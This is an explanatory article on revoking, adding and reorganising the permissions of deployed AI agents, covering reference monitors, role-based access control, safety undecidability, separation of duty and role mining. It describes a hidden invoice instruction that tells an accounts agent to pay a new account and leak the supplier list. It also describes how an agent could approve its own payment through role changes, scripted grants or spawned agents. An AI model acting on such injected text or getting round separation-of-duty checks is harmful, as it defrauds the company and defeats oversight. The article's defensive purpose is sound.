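# Changing the permissions of deployed AI agents: revoking, adding and reorganising access without losing security

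## Agents, permissions and the kinds of change

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools. It might read a file, query a database or send an e-mail, then use the result to choose its next step. The organisation that runs the agent decides which tools and data it may use, and these permissions rarely stay fixed. Someone may change them while the agent is in use because a supplier system has closed, one team has taken over another's work, or an audit has found that the agent can see payroll records it doesn't need. Research on such changes for agents is still new. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 systems through which users can set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let the user change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

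A hypothetical accounts agent at a mid-sized company reads supplier invoices, looks up suppliers in the company's records, prepares payments, and sends e-mail about them. It may not approve payments; a manager does that.

### How an agent calls a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the company's Claude models use tools. A developer's application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model responds with prose or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "prepare payment" with a supplier number and an amount. The application, not the model, performs the operation using those arguments and returns the result. The model then makes another call or stops. The accounts agent may need half a dozen rounds to process a single invoice.

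An organisation can put a check between an agent's request to use a tool and the tool's execution, but not for every tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually sees the call only after it is complete. The customer's main choice is then whether to enable the tool.

The list of tools can also change while an agent is running. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a server change its set of tools over time and show different tools to callers with different authorisation. It also lets the model find and call tools automatically, though a human should always be able to refuse a call.

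### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every tool call against the policy before the call runs. The policy is the organisation's set of rules for which calls and data accesses it allows. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed the reference monitor to the US Air Force as a defence against users with legitimate accounts who write hostile programs. Anderson pictured the policy as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that consults the matrix had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. One commercial operating system of the day failed on size alone, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a current catalogue entry, states the requirements in nearly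 the same words.

*ActGov* (2026) applies this design to agents. The model proposes a call, the system reduces the call and the relevant history to a small record of fixed form, and a deterministic function returns "allow" or "deny" for that record. The tool runs only if the function returns "allow". The decision does not use the free text of the conversation. *Agenra* (2026) requires that forbidden calls be blocked even when the agent proposes them deliberately, so its agent can request execution but cannot edit the policy or issue approvals. A monitor of this kind can enforce only the rules that someone has written.

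*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence, and products have adopted it. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks every tool call against policy at a gateway, while Microsoft's Agent 365 service routes traffic for registered tool servers through its own gateway. Anderson's second requirement, that the check always be invoked, fails for any server that an agent can reach without going through the gateway.

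### Prompt injection, and why the model does not guard itself

A model cannot be relied on to follow rules written into its instructions, though writing them there would be less work. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably keep them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding an attacker's instructions in material the agent will read. For example, a supplier's invoice might carry a line in white type telling the reader to pay a new bank account and send the supplier list to an outside address. The accounts agent cannot avoid reading that line because its job is to read invoices.

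Models have become much better at ignoring such text. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, among mid-2026 models, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser agents, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 scenarios. Schneier still holds that prevention is impossible in the general case. Even a low success rate matters for an agent that handles post all year, since an attacker can send as many invoices as they like. The model can also err without an attacker, for instance by making up a supplier number. A language model fails two of Anderson's requirements, because outside text can alter its behaviour and nobody can analyse it completely.

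Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) partly disagree. In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, they argue that access control should become part of how an agent reasons, because fixed yes-or-no rules are too blunt. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst ask for the same financial report, and the analyst gets an overview with the client names masked. A plain monitor could only have refused the analyst's request. But theirs is a position paper without experiments, and even they put the decision in an engine separate from the model that does the task, because a model in charge of its own security is open to the manipulation it should stop. It remains disputed whether the separate engine may itself be a language model. Michael and Roesner object that such an engine is still vulnerable to injection.

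### Roles, attributes and tokens

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a standard way to organise a policy. Administrators attach permissions to roles and then assign the roles to people or programs. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the model its usual notation. There are three sets, the users U, the roles R and the permissions P, and two relations between them:

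- UA ⊆ U × R, the user assignment. The pair (u, r) is in UA when user u holds role r.
- PA ⊆ P × R, the permission assignment. The pair (p, r) is in PA when role r carries permission p.

Both relations are many-to-many. Sandhu and colleagues treat a user as a human being for simplicity, but they note that the concept extends to autonomous agents, so the accounts agent can be a member of U. A role hierarchy RH puts some roles above others, and a senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it, as a physician's role inherits from that of a health-care provider. A user works in sessions, activating some of the assigned roles in each. The permissions available in a session s are

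perms(s) = { p : (p, r′) ∈ PA for some r′ ≤ r, where r is a role active in s }.

The American standards institute ANSI adopted a later version of the model in 2004, as NIST, the US standards agency, records in its history of the subject. For the accounts department the assignments are short:

| Role | Permissions | Holder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InvoiceReader | read an invoice, look up a supplier | accounts agent |
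| PaymentPreparer | prepare a payment, send e-mail | accounts agent |
| PaymentApprover | approve a payment | manager |

The department also wants separation of duty, a long-standing safeguard against fraud, so that nobody both prepares and approves payments. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the static form as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and no user may hold n or more of them. Here the pair is ({PaymentPreparer, PaymentApprover}, 2). Inherited roles count too, since otherwise a user could get around the rule by holding a "finance lead" role senior to both. The dynamic form lets a user hold conflicting roles but not activate them together. For example, someone who is both cashier and cashier supervisor must deactivate the cashier role before acting as supervisor.

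Both forms count user identifiers, and Sandhu and colleagues warn that the control fails when one person has two identifiers. A company could easily create the same problem with agents by giving PaymentApprover to a second copy of the accounts agent. This would formally satisfy the rule, but both copies would read the same poisoned invoice and might well both be deceived by it.

Two other approaches are often used alongside roles. Attribute-based control decides whether to allow a request based on its properties. Rules in *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) can refer to the agent's identity and role, the tool's arguments, a message's destination address, and what happened earlier in the session. Capability-based control issues unforgeable tokens, each granting a specific right. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, uses time-limited spending authorisations in much this way.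 Real policies mix the approaches. For example, one role in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) inherits the rights of a network-topology reader, adds one operation, and accepts only data-centre names that begin with dc1, dc2 or dc3.

### Revoking, adding and reorganising

In this notation, a revocation removes a pair and an addition inserts one. Removing (accounts agent, PaymentPreparer) from UA affects one agent, whereas removing (send e-mail, PaymentPreparer) from PA affects every holder of the role or of any role senior to it. A reorganisation changes R or RH, for example by splitting PaymentPreparer into one role for domestic suppliers and one for foreign ones. A reorganisation meant to leave everyone's access unchanged may still alter it.

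An update's effect on security depends on how it changes the calls that get through. An update is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, which software can test for some policy languages. It is an expansion if the new policy allows at least one call that the old one did not. The length of the policy text is a poor guide to which kind of change has occurred, because deleting a rule can expand access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for agents in which each folder follows the rule of its nearest parent unless it has its own. If a folder has a "deny" rule and its parent has an "allow" rule, deleting the "deny" rule opens the folder to the agent.

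Organisations can make any of these changes in two ways. One is an incremental update, which alters part of the policy and leaves the rest in place. In YoloFS, for example, when an agent tries to access a file that was not anticipated in the policy, the user can add or refine a rule while the task runs. The monitor can also make such a change without a human. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection (2026)* models a monitor that may revoke a tool as soon as the agent has read untrusted text.

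Full regeneration replaces the whole policy with one derived from tasks, logs or requirements. *AgentGuardian* (2026) learns its rules from records of past runs and ties each rule to an agent's role and a tool. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) computes a new permission set for every task. It argues that companies settled for roles only because nobody could set up a human employee's access anew for each job, whereas an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a program can set up the access. Regeneration removes leftover permissions that piecemeal editing would keep. But if the logs cover only the spring, it can also remove a permission that the accounts agent needs once a year.

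### Safety and workflow preservation

That last risk differs in kind from a leak or a theft, so the two need separate names. Safety means that no forbidden effect can occur under the policy. Workflow preservation means that every legitimate sequence of calls that worked before an update still works after it.

An update can keep a policy safe but stop the agent from completing work it used to do. Suppose the company removes the "send e-mail" permission from PaymentPreparer after a scare about leaked supplier data. Every remaining call was available before, so a policy that was safe stays safe. But the agent used to prepare a payment and then notify the supplier, and that sequence now fails at the last step. In the extreme case, a policy that allows no calls is safe but prevents the agent from doing any of its work.

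In the reverse case, the manager goes on leave, and an administrator drops the separation rule and gives the agent PaymentApprover as well. Every sequence that worked before still works, but the agent can now both prepare and approve a payment to an account named in a poisoned invoice.

### What the agent does between two updates

An administrator who changes a fixed program's access can read the code and list the calls it will make. An agent chooses its calls at run time, so the administrator can't list them in advance, and if one call is refused, the agent may try another tool to achieve the same end. Human employees also improvise, but they do so slowly and seldom follow instructions hidden in a document such as an invoice. An agent may make thousands of calls between one policy change and the next, and something it has read may influence any of them.

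An agent's earlier calls can have effects that the next policy does not account for. Suppose the accounts agent holds the PaymentPreparer role on Monday and prepares a payment. On Tuesday the company reorganises and replaces that role with PaymentApprover, and the agent approves the payment it prepared on Monday. The agent never holds both roles at once, so it satisfies the static separation rule on both days, and checking either policy alone finds nothing wrong. RBAC was never meant to catch this. Sandhu and colleagues expected policies to "evolve incrementally", but they left the control of sequences of operations to be built on top of the model. The company needs to keep a record of who prepared each payment or clear pending payments before it changes the roles.

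### Kinds of evidence

Proofs in access-control theory cover every sequence of steps a model permits, which testing cannot do, but they hold only as far as the model fits the system. The formal results of *Agenra*, for example, assume one call at a time, but many agents make several at once. Machine-checked comparisons of two policies can examine all possible requests and produce a specific call on which the policies differ. These comparisons work from the policy texts, so they don't account for past actions such as Monday's payment unless somebody writes the history into the rules.

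Experiments with running agents measure how often an agent finishes its work after a change and how often an attack succeeds, which proofs do not cover. The results apply to the particular models and tasks tested, and a better attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. Tests of distributed revocation measure how long a withdrawn permission keeps working on other machines, and tests of agent memory check whether data remains after permission to read it has ended. Reports from deployed products show which controls people have, but they are the least controlled evidence because outsiders usually see only the interface. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and could not inspect the internal policy of any.

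## Whether a series of permission changes can break a security rule

A series of permission changes may give an agent access that nobody intended, even though each change can look harmless to the administrator who makes it. Computer scientists began studying this problem in the 1970s, for operating systems whose users share files. Their results also apply to agents because they depend only on which steps the rules permit, not on who takes them or why.

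### A matrix that changes

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave a formal model of an access matrix and of the rules for changing it. Their model has a set S of subjects (users and running programs), a set O of objects such as files, and a matrix P whose cell P[s, o] holds the rights of subject s to object o. Subjects are objects too, so one subject can hold rights over another. Only commands can change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. A command for sharing a file might be:

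share(x, y, f): if own ∈ P[x, f], then enter read into P[y, f]

Subjects may run any command whose conditions hold, in any order. This suits agents, since nobody knows the order of an agent's calls beforehand.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, from a given starting matrix, can put a right into a cell that did not hold it before. An administrator usually has one cell in mind, and might want to know whether the accounts agent could ever gain the right to approve payments. Owners can always share their files, so nearly every useful system would fail the test if owners' actions counted. Harrison and colleagues therefore first remove the "reliable" subjects from the matrix, meaning those the administrator trusts not to pass the right on, so any finding of safety depends on which subjects the administrator trusts.

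Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the 1976 definition counts a leak whenever a subject loses a right and later gets it back. By that standard, a company that suspends the accounts agent's e-mail permission for a weekend and restores it on Monday has leaked a right. Tripunitara and Li prefer to compare each later matrix with the starting one, so that restoring the permission doesn't count as a leak.

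### Why no general test exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. Their proof uses the Turing machine, an abstract computer that has a finite set of states and moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof shows how to build an access matrix that imitates any given machine:

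- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject at the machine's present position.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command. Suppose the machine, in state q and reading X, should write Y, move left and enter state p. The command checks that s owns s′ and that s′ holds q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X from that cell, enters Y there, and enters p into P[s, s].
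- When the machine runs past the used part of the tape, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix reproduces the machine's steps exactly. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for safety could therefore also determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Tripunitara and Li later showed that the question is also undecidable for a single given cell.

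This result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. A program can also search for unsafe states. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) describes a search that follows chains of commands in which one command adds a right that the next one requires. If the search finds an unsafe state, it also gives the steps that lead there, but finding none doesn't prove that the system is safe.

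Restricting the commands can make the question decidable. The last two rows of this table come from Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

| Restriction on the commands | Safety question |
| --- | --- |
| None | Undecidable |
| One operation per command | Decidable, NP-complete |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Decidable, PSPACE-complete |
| No deletion or destruction, up to two conditions per command | Undecidable |
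| No deletion or destruction, one condition per command | Decidable |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder. Harrison and colleagues thought the one-operation case was too weak for real systems, because a single command could not both create a file and make someone its owner. Their proof for that case contained a mistake about deletions, which Tripunitara and Li corrected without changing the result.

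The third row matters most for agents. It applies to a company with a fixed list of agents and tools. If agents can start other agents, it applies only if the company caps their number. Even with a cap, checking whether changes can break a rule is very slow in the worst case.

Other schemes avoid undecidability by fixing the commands in advance. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* gives an algorithm that decides safety in the Graham-Denning scheme, an older set of rules for sharing rights, in time that grows with the cube of the input size. Users can therefore share rights at their own discretion without making safety undecidable.

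### Who may change which role

Most organisations change roles rather than cells in a matrix, and they split the work among several administrators. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, set out rules for who may make which change. Two relations govern the assignment of users to roles:

- can_assign(a, c, T) lets a member of administrative role a put a user into any role in the set T, provided that the user's current roles satisfy the precondition c.
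- can_revoke(a, T) lets a member of a remove any user from any role in T. It has no precondition.

A precondition may require some roles and exclude others. In the paper's example, a project's security officer can make Bob an engineer on the project only if Bob already belongs to the engineering department, and can't make Bob project lead at all. The accounts department could use these rules, where ¬ means "not":

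can_assign(FinanceAdmin, InvoiceReader ∧ ¬PaymentApprover, {PaymentPreparer})

can_assign(FinanceAdmin, InvoiceReader ∧ ¬PaymentPreparer, {PaymentApprover})

can_revoke(FinanceAdmin, {PaymentPreparer, PaymentApprover})

The system checks a precondition only when an administrator assigns a role. If a more senior administrator, working under looser rules, later gives the agent a role that the precondition excluded, the earlier assignment still stands. Sandhu and colleagues intended this, and they rely on separate constraints to bind every administrator. A company that wants nobody to hold both payment roles should therefore also state that as a constraint.

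Revoking a role can also leave its permissions in place. The basic form of revocation removes only a user's direct membership of a role. If the accounts agent also holds a "finance lead" role senior to PaymentPreparer, removing it from PaymentPreparer does not change its permissions, because it inherits the same ones through the senior role. ARBAC97 has a stronger form that removes the user from the senior roles too. By default, this form has no effect if the administrator lacks authority over even one of those roles.

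### Which roles a user can reach

Under such rules, the safety question is a reachability problem, which asks whether a given user can ever come to hold a given role. The problem is decidable because a user can hold only finitely many combinations of roles, but it can still be slow to solve. Jha, Li and colleagues showed in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* that it is PSPACE-complete in general. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues reached the same result in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* and connected the problem with planning in artificial intelligence, where a program looks for a series of actions that leads to a goal.

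Jha and colleagues then removed features one at a time to find the source of the difficulty.

| What the rules contain | Reachability |
| --- | --- |
| Revocation, together with exclusions in preconditions or mutually exclusive roles | PSPACE-complete |
| The same exclusions without revocation | NP-complete |
| Revocation, with preconditions that only require roles and no mutually exclusive roles | Polynomial time |
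| Revocation and mutually exclusive roles, with no preconditions | Polynomial time |

Without revocation, a user can gain each role only once, so the number of assignments can't exceed the number of roles. When the rules allow revocation and also require some roles to be absent before others can be assigned, a user may have to gain and lose roles many times, and the shortest series of changes leading to a role can be exponentially long. If the rules never require a role to be absent, losing a role never helps a user gain another. A program can then keep adding roles until the rules permit no more, and check whether the user has the role in question.

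Separation of duty is itself an exclusion, so combining it with preconditions puts the accounts department's policy in a class that is hard to analyse. The department could drop the preconditions and rely on the constraint alone. Analysis would then be fast, but an administrator could assign people to roles without regard to their existing duties. Jha and colleagues note that Oracle's database has no preconditions on role assignment.

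Administrators may also have questions beyond whether one user can reach one role. Li and Tripunitara (2004) studied rules whose preconditions contain no exclusions in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*. They found fast algorithms for questions that compare a changing group with a fixed list, such as whether anyone outside three named people can ever hold two permissions together. When both groups can change, as in asking whether everyone able to read a document will always be an employee, the problem is coNP-hard, roughly as difficult as an NP-complete one. Their fast algorithms can also check whether a user keeps a permission in every reachable state, which covers part of workflow preservation, but only for single permissions, not sequences of calls.

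These are worst-case results, and ordinary policies may be easier to analyse. Jha and colleagues ran two existing analysis tools on policies written by hand or generated at random. Neither tool could finish one random policy with 100 roles and 250 rules until a preliminary step discarded all but the 20 rules relevant to the question. Each tool then took less than a second. Another policy had only 25 roles, but 57 of its 79 rules remained after that step, and one tool took 73 seconds while the other ran out of memory. Running time evidently depends more on the number of relevant rules than on the size of the organisation. Neither policy came from a real company, but the result is encouraging for large organisations like Dresdner Bank, whose system had about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles according to Li and Tripunitara.

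### Properties that every change preserves

An administrator can often avoid searching through sequences altogether by finding an inductive invariant. This is a property that is true at the start and that every permitted change preserves. If each single step keeps the property, no number of steps can break it. Formally, let I be a property of states:

- I holds in the starting state.
- If I holds in a state and a permitted change leads from that state to another, I holds in the new state too.

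Then I holds in every reachable state.

A small system in Tripunitara and Li's paper can illustrate the method. Alice owns a file, and nobody has the right to read any file. The commands let subjects create files, destroy them, transfer ownership and grant the right to read. The grant command works only if the granter already owns the file and has the right to read it. The invariant to check is "no cell contains read". Creating or transferring a file adds only ownership to a cell, and destroying one adds nothing. The grant command can't run, because it requires a right that nobody has. So the right to read never appears, even though subjects can create files without limit and no general algorithm covers such systems.

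Choosing the property is difficult because a true statement may still fail the second test. Suppose that only holders of a "trained approver" role can become payment approvers, and that no rule lets anyone give that role to the accounts agent. The agent will then never become an approver. But "the agent is not an approver" isn't an inductive invariant on its own, because it would still be true if the agent had somehow become a trained approver, and one permission change could then make it false. "The agent is neither a trained approver nor an approver" is an inductive invariant, and it implies the statement the company cares about.

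An invariant is guaranteed only for the changes its proof covers. If the company writes a new can_assign rule, someone has to check that rule as well. In Li and Tripunitara's method, trusted administrators repeat the analysis before making any change that falls outside the rules, and make the change only if the security property would still hold.

### Prepared on Monday, approved on Tuesday

One invariant of the FinanceAdmin rules above is that nobody holds both PaymentPreparer and PaymentApprover. Suppose these are the only rules that affect the two roles and no role is senior to both. The invariant is true at the start, and it stays true after any number of changes because each role can be assigned only when the other is absent, and revocation can only remove a role. The rules still permit the sequence sketched earlier, in which the accounts agent's duties change between Monday and Tuesday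 while a payment is pending.

| Step | What happens | Agent's payment role afterwards | The payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent prepares the payment | PaymentPreparer | Awaiting approval |
| 2 | An administrator removes PaymentPreparer | None | Awaiting approval |
| 3 | The administrator assigns PaymentApprover | PaymentApprover | Awaiting approval |
| 4 | The agent approves the payment | PaymentApprover | Paid |

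The precondition holds in step 3 because the agent is no longer a preparer. The invariant and both static and dynamic separation of duty hold after every step. Yet the agent has prepared and approved the same payment, which the rule is meant to prevent.

The proof is correct, but it concerns who holds which role. The danger comes from a tool call that the agent made between two role changes, and the state in the proof doesn't include that call. Jha and colleagues use a similar model for a bank in which nobody may be both cashier and loan officer. A cashier can become a loan officer if three administrators each carry out one step. Their cooperation guards against a rogue administrator, but the model doesn't record any work that the former cashier left unfinished. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) includes pending operations among the things that access control must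 account for while an agent runs.

### Remembering who did what

The traditional remedy is history-based separation of duty, in which the permission to act on an item depends on who has already acted on it. The company adds a record, Prepared, of pairs (u, p) in which user u prepared or amended payment p. The rule for approval becomes:

u may approve p only if u holds PaymentApprover and (u, p) ∉ Prepared.

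The invariant is now "nobody has both prepared and approved the same payment". The new condition stops an approval from breaking it, and a role change can't break it because assigning or revoking a role doesn't change the record. The company must also stop anyone from amending a payment they have approved, or the agent could approve a payment first and change the bank account afterwards. With these checks in place, the company could let one person hold both roles, as long as that person never used both on the same payment.

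David Brewer and Michael Nash applied the same idea to reading in their 1989 Chinese Wall model, which they designed for financial firms whose analysts advise competing companies. The firm sorts its clients into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks and oil companies. An analyst who has read nothing may open any client's files. After reading Bank A's files, the analyst may no longer read Bank B's but can still read those of one oil company. A second rule restricts writing, because an analyst could otherwise copy Bank A's secrets into the oil company's files, where a colleague who advises Bank B might read them. The analyst's permissions change as they work, without an administrator doing anything.

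Such rules have drawbacks that role checks don't. The monitor needs a complete record that is kept through every reorganisation, and every monitor that can approve a payment must use that same record. Work can also stall. If the agent prepared forty payments before it became the only approver, all forty must wait until somebody else can approve them. In Brewer and Nash's model, a firm that advises five banks in one class needs at least five analysts to cover them. An agent that reads widely will quickly run out of choices about whose data to read, and starting a new agent restores those choices only if nothing the old one learned carries over.

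An alternative that needs no permanent record is to clear or reassign pending payments before each role change. This works only if the administrator knows about every pending payment and stops the agent from creating more before the change takes effect.

### When the agent can ask for grants or make them

The classical analyses separate the people who administer a policy from those who only use it, and they let the analyst name some administrators as trusted. This seems reasonable in the example of the pending payment, where a human administrator decided on steps 2 and 3. But if the company replaces that person with a script that grants any role change satisfying the preconditions, the agent can prepare a payment, ask to give up its role, ask for the approver's role, and approve the payment, all within seconds. A fraudulent invoice could contain instructions to do this. For the purpose of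 the analysis, the agent has become an administrator, although it holds no administrative role. The analyst should therefore remove the script from the trusted list, and probably also any human who approves nearly every request.

Refusing all such requests would be safe but impractical for many tasks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* observes that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its permissions, because the agent may not know which file or tool it needs until it sees earlier results.

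Answering an agent's permission request can also change the policy. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines systems in which whoever answers an agent's permission prompts can attach a policy update, such as a lasting rule, to the answer. A party whom the operator trusted only to answer prompts can use these updates to rewrite the operator's policy. The paper demonstrates this on a widely deployed coding agent and shows that checking each decision separately gives no guarantee over a whole run. It also proves that a system that keeps no record of who wrote each restriction can safely accept only updates that leave every existing denial in force. A system that keeps such a record can let each party lift the restrictions that party imposed, but no others. The first limit amounts to an inductive invariant, because whatever the operator denied at the start remains denied after every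 update.

Formal analysis also becomes harder when users can gain administrative powers. If administrative roles are fixed, a program that checks whether the accounts agent can become an approver needs to track only that agent's roles. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, Yang, Gofman and colleagues study policies that let users acquire administrative roles. The program must then track every user's roles, because a change to one user's roles may let that user promote another. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato report in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that tracking all users was the only known method at the time, and that it produced too many combinations for practical tools.

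Designers of agent systems have proposed limits on what agents can grant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions an agent may give to others, much as can_assign does for administrators. It argues that an agent may be competent to use a permission without being able to judge whether another agent should have it. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can extend themselves, an agent can grant permissions to the agents it has started but never to itself.

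A ban on self-grants would stop the accounts agent from giving itself the approver's role, but the agent might still be able to start a second agent and obtain the role for that one. Because the second agent has its own identifier, the record of who prepared the payment would not stop it from approving that payment. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns more generally that separation of duty turns into self-approval if agents can approve one another's requests. The company can prevent this by recording which agent started which, and by refusing an approval whenever the preparer and the approver trace back to the same agent. Permissions that agents pass along a chain need the same kind of record. One fraudulent invoice could still deceive two agents started independently, so the company may want a human to approve large payments.

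## Adjusting existing roles or generating a new policy

A company whose agents have gained permissions one request at a time can keep editing their roles or generate a new set. Editing keeps the decisions that people have already reviewed, including exceptions whose reasons only one manager remembers. It also keeps permissions that no agent needs any more, because unlike missing permissions, they don't cause visible failures. A new policy can remove them, but only if the program that generates it starts from what the agents need. If it starts from the permissions they already hold, the new roles will include the unneeded ones too.

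### Finding roles in existing permissions

Role mining starts from what users already hold. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) gives the standard definition. The input is a set of users U, a set of permissions P, a relation UPA ⊆ U × P that lists who holds what, and a number r. The program must find at most r roles, with assignments UA and PA, such that

(u, p) ∈ UPA if and only if some role ρ has (u, ρ) ∈ UA and (ρ, p) ∈ PA.

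Without the limit r, this would be trivial, since every user could have a private role. Finding the smallest number of roles is NP-hard, so it can be very slow in the worst case. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) credits Vaidya and colleagues with the proof. They started from the set basis problem, which was already known to be hard. The goal in that problem is to find the smallest collection of sets whose unions produce every set on a given list. If each set on the list is one user's permissions, each set in the collection is a role.

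The same problem can be drawn as a graph, with a line from each user to each permission that user holds. A role is a biclique, which is a group of users and a group of permissions with a line from every user to every permission. Finding the fewest roles means finding the fewest bicliques that together cover all the lines. A company may want to cap the number of permissions in a role so that administrators can understand it, but *Constrained Role Mining* (2012) shows that the problem remains NP-complete with such a cap.

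Real organisations seem to be easier than the worst case. *Breaking the Trade-Off*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, shrinks the graph before solving it, without losing the best solution. The reduction removed more than 99% of the lines in 26 of 31 real systems, and the method simplified existing role structures by 53% on average. A company with a few dozen agents will probably find it harder to judge whether the new roles make sense than to compute them. In *A bag of words model for efficient discovery of roles*, Blundo and Cimato leave checking whether mined roles match actual jobs to a later validation step.

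### Four agents and four permissions

Suppose the finance department now runs four agents. The accounts agent works as before. An enquiry agent answers suppliers' questions by e-mail, an audit agent checks invoices, and an expenses agent prepares repayments to staff and tells them when to expect the money.

| Agent | Read invoices | Look up suppliers | Prepare payments | Send e-mail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
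| Accounts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Enquiry | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Audit | yes | yes | no | no |
| Expenses | no | no | yes | yes |

Each of the four agents currently has its own role. A role miner can reproduce the matrix exactly with three roles. InvoiceReader grants the first two permissions, PaymentPreparer grants the last two, and a new role, Mailer, grants only "send e-mail". The accounts agent holds InvoiceReader and PaymentPreparer, the enquiry agent holds InvoiceReader and Mailer, and the other two agents hold one role each. Two roles can't be enough, because they combine into at most three different sets of permissions and the agents hold four.

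An administrator who wants only two roles has to accept an approximate match. *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise* defends such matches because the original matrix may contain mistakes, and roles that reproduce them would make matters worse. It calls a solution δ-consistent if the access it produces matches the original to within δ. Here the miner could drop Mailer and leave the enquiry agent with only InvoiceReader, which takes away its e-mail access. Or it could give the agent PaymentPreparer, which keeps its e-mail access but also lets it prepare payments. Each solution differs from the original in one cell out of sixteen, so a miner that only counts differences would rate them equally.

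These two errors have very different consequences for the company. The lost permission stops the enquiry agent from doing its job, and somebody will notice within the hour. The wrongly added one lets an agent that reads messages from strangers start payments, without visibly breaking anything. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* criticises an established approximate version of the problem for failing to separate the two kinds of error. The company could forbid additions outright and have someone review each loss.

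Even an exact match leaves something open. A second set of three roles also reproduces the matrix:

| Role | First structure | Second structure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InvoiceReader | read invoices, look up suppliers; held by accounts, enquiry, audit | the same |
| PaymentPreparer | prepare payments, send e-mail; held by accounts, expenses | prepare payments; held by accounts, expenses |
| Mailer | send e-mail; held by enquiry | send e-mail; held by accounts, enquiry, expenses |

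After a leak of supplier data, an administrator removes "send e-mail" from Mailer. In the second structure, this stops all three agents that could send e-mail. In the first, it stops only the enquiry agent, and the other two can still send e-mail. If the administrator instead lets Mailer attach files, one agent gains that ability in the first structure and three gain it in the second. Each agent has the same permissions under both structures on the day of the rebuild, so comparing permissions that day would not reveal these differences.

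Rules that refer to roles by name have a similar weakness. The department's separation rule names PaymentPreparer and PaymentApprover. If a rebuild moves "prepare payments" into a role with another name, the rule remains in place but no longer prevents anything. Blundo and Cimato note that role miners can take mutually exclusive roles into account, but someone has to supply that constraint because the matrix doesn't contain it.

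### Staying close to the roles in use

Minimal-perturbation role mining takes both the user-permission matrix and the existing roles as input. It looks for a small set of roles that reproduces the matrix and resembles the existing set, with a weight that sets how much resemblance counts. A typical program uses the permission sets that users hold, and the overlaps between them, as candidate roles. It scores each candidate on how much of the matrix it covers and how closely it resembles an existing role, then picks the highest-scoring candidates until they cover the whole matrix. A later variant does the same for role hierarchies.

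The usual measure of resemblance is the Jaccard coefficient, which Blundo and Cimato also use. For two roles with permission sets a and b it is

J(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|.

To compare two sets of roles, the program matches each role with its closest counterpart in the other set and averages the similarity scores. In the example, InvoiceReader and Mailer have the same permissions in both structures and score 1. PaymentPreparer shares one of two permissions with its counterpart and scores ½. The average is 5/6, or about 0.83, which indicates that the structures are similar. Because the measure compares only what the roles contain, it counts Mailer as unchanged even though the number of agents holding it has gone from one to three. This change in holders is why the later edits have such different effects.

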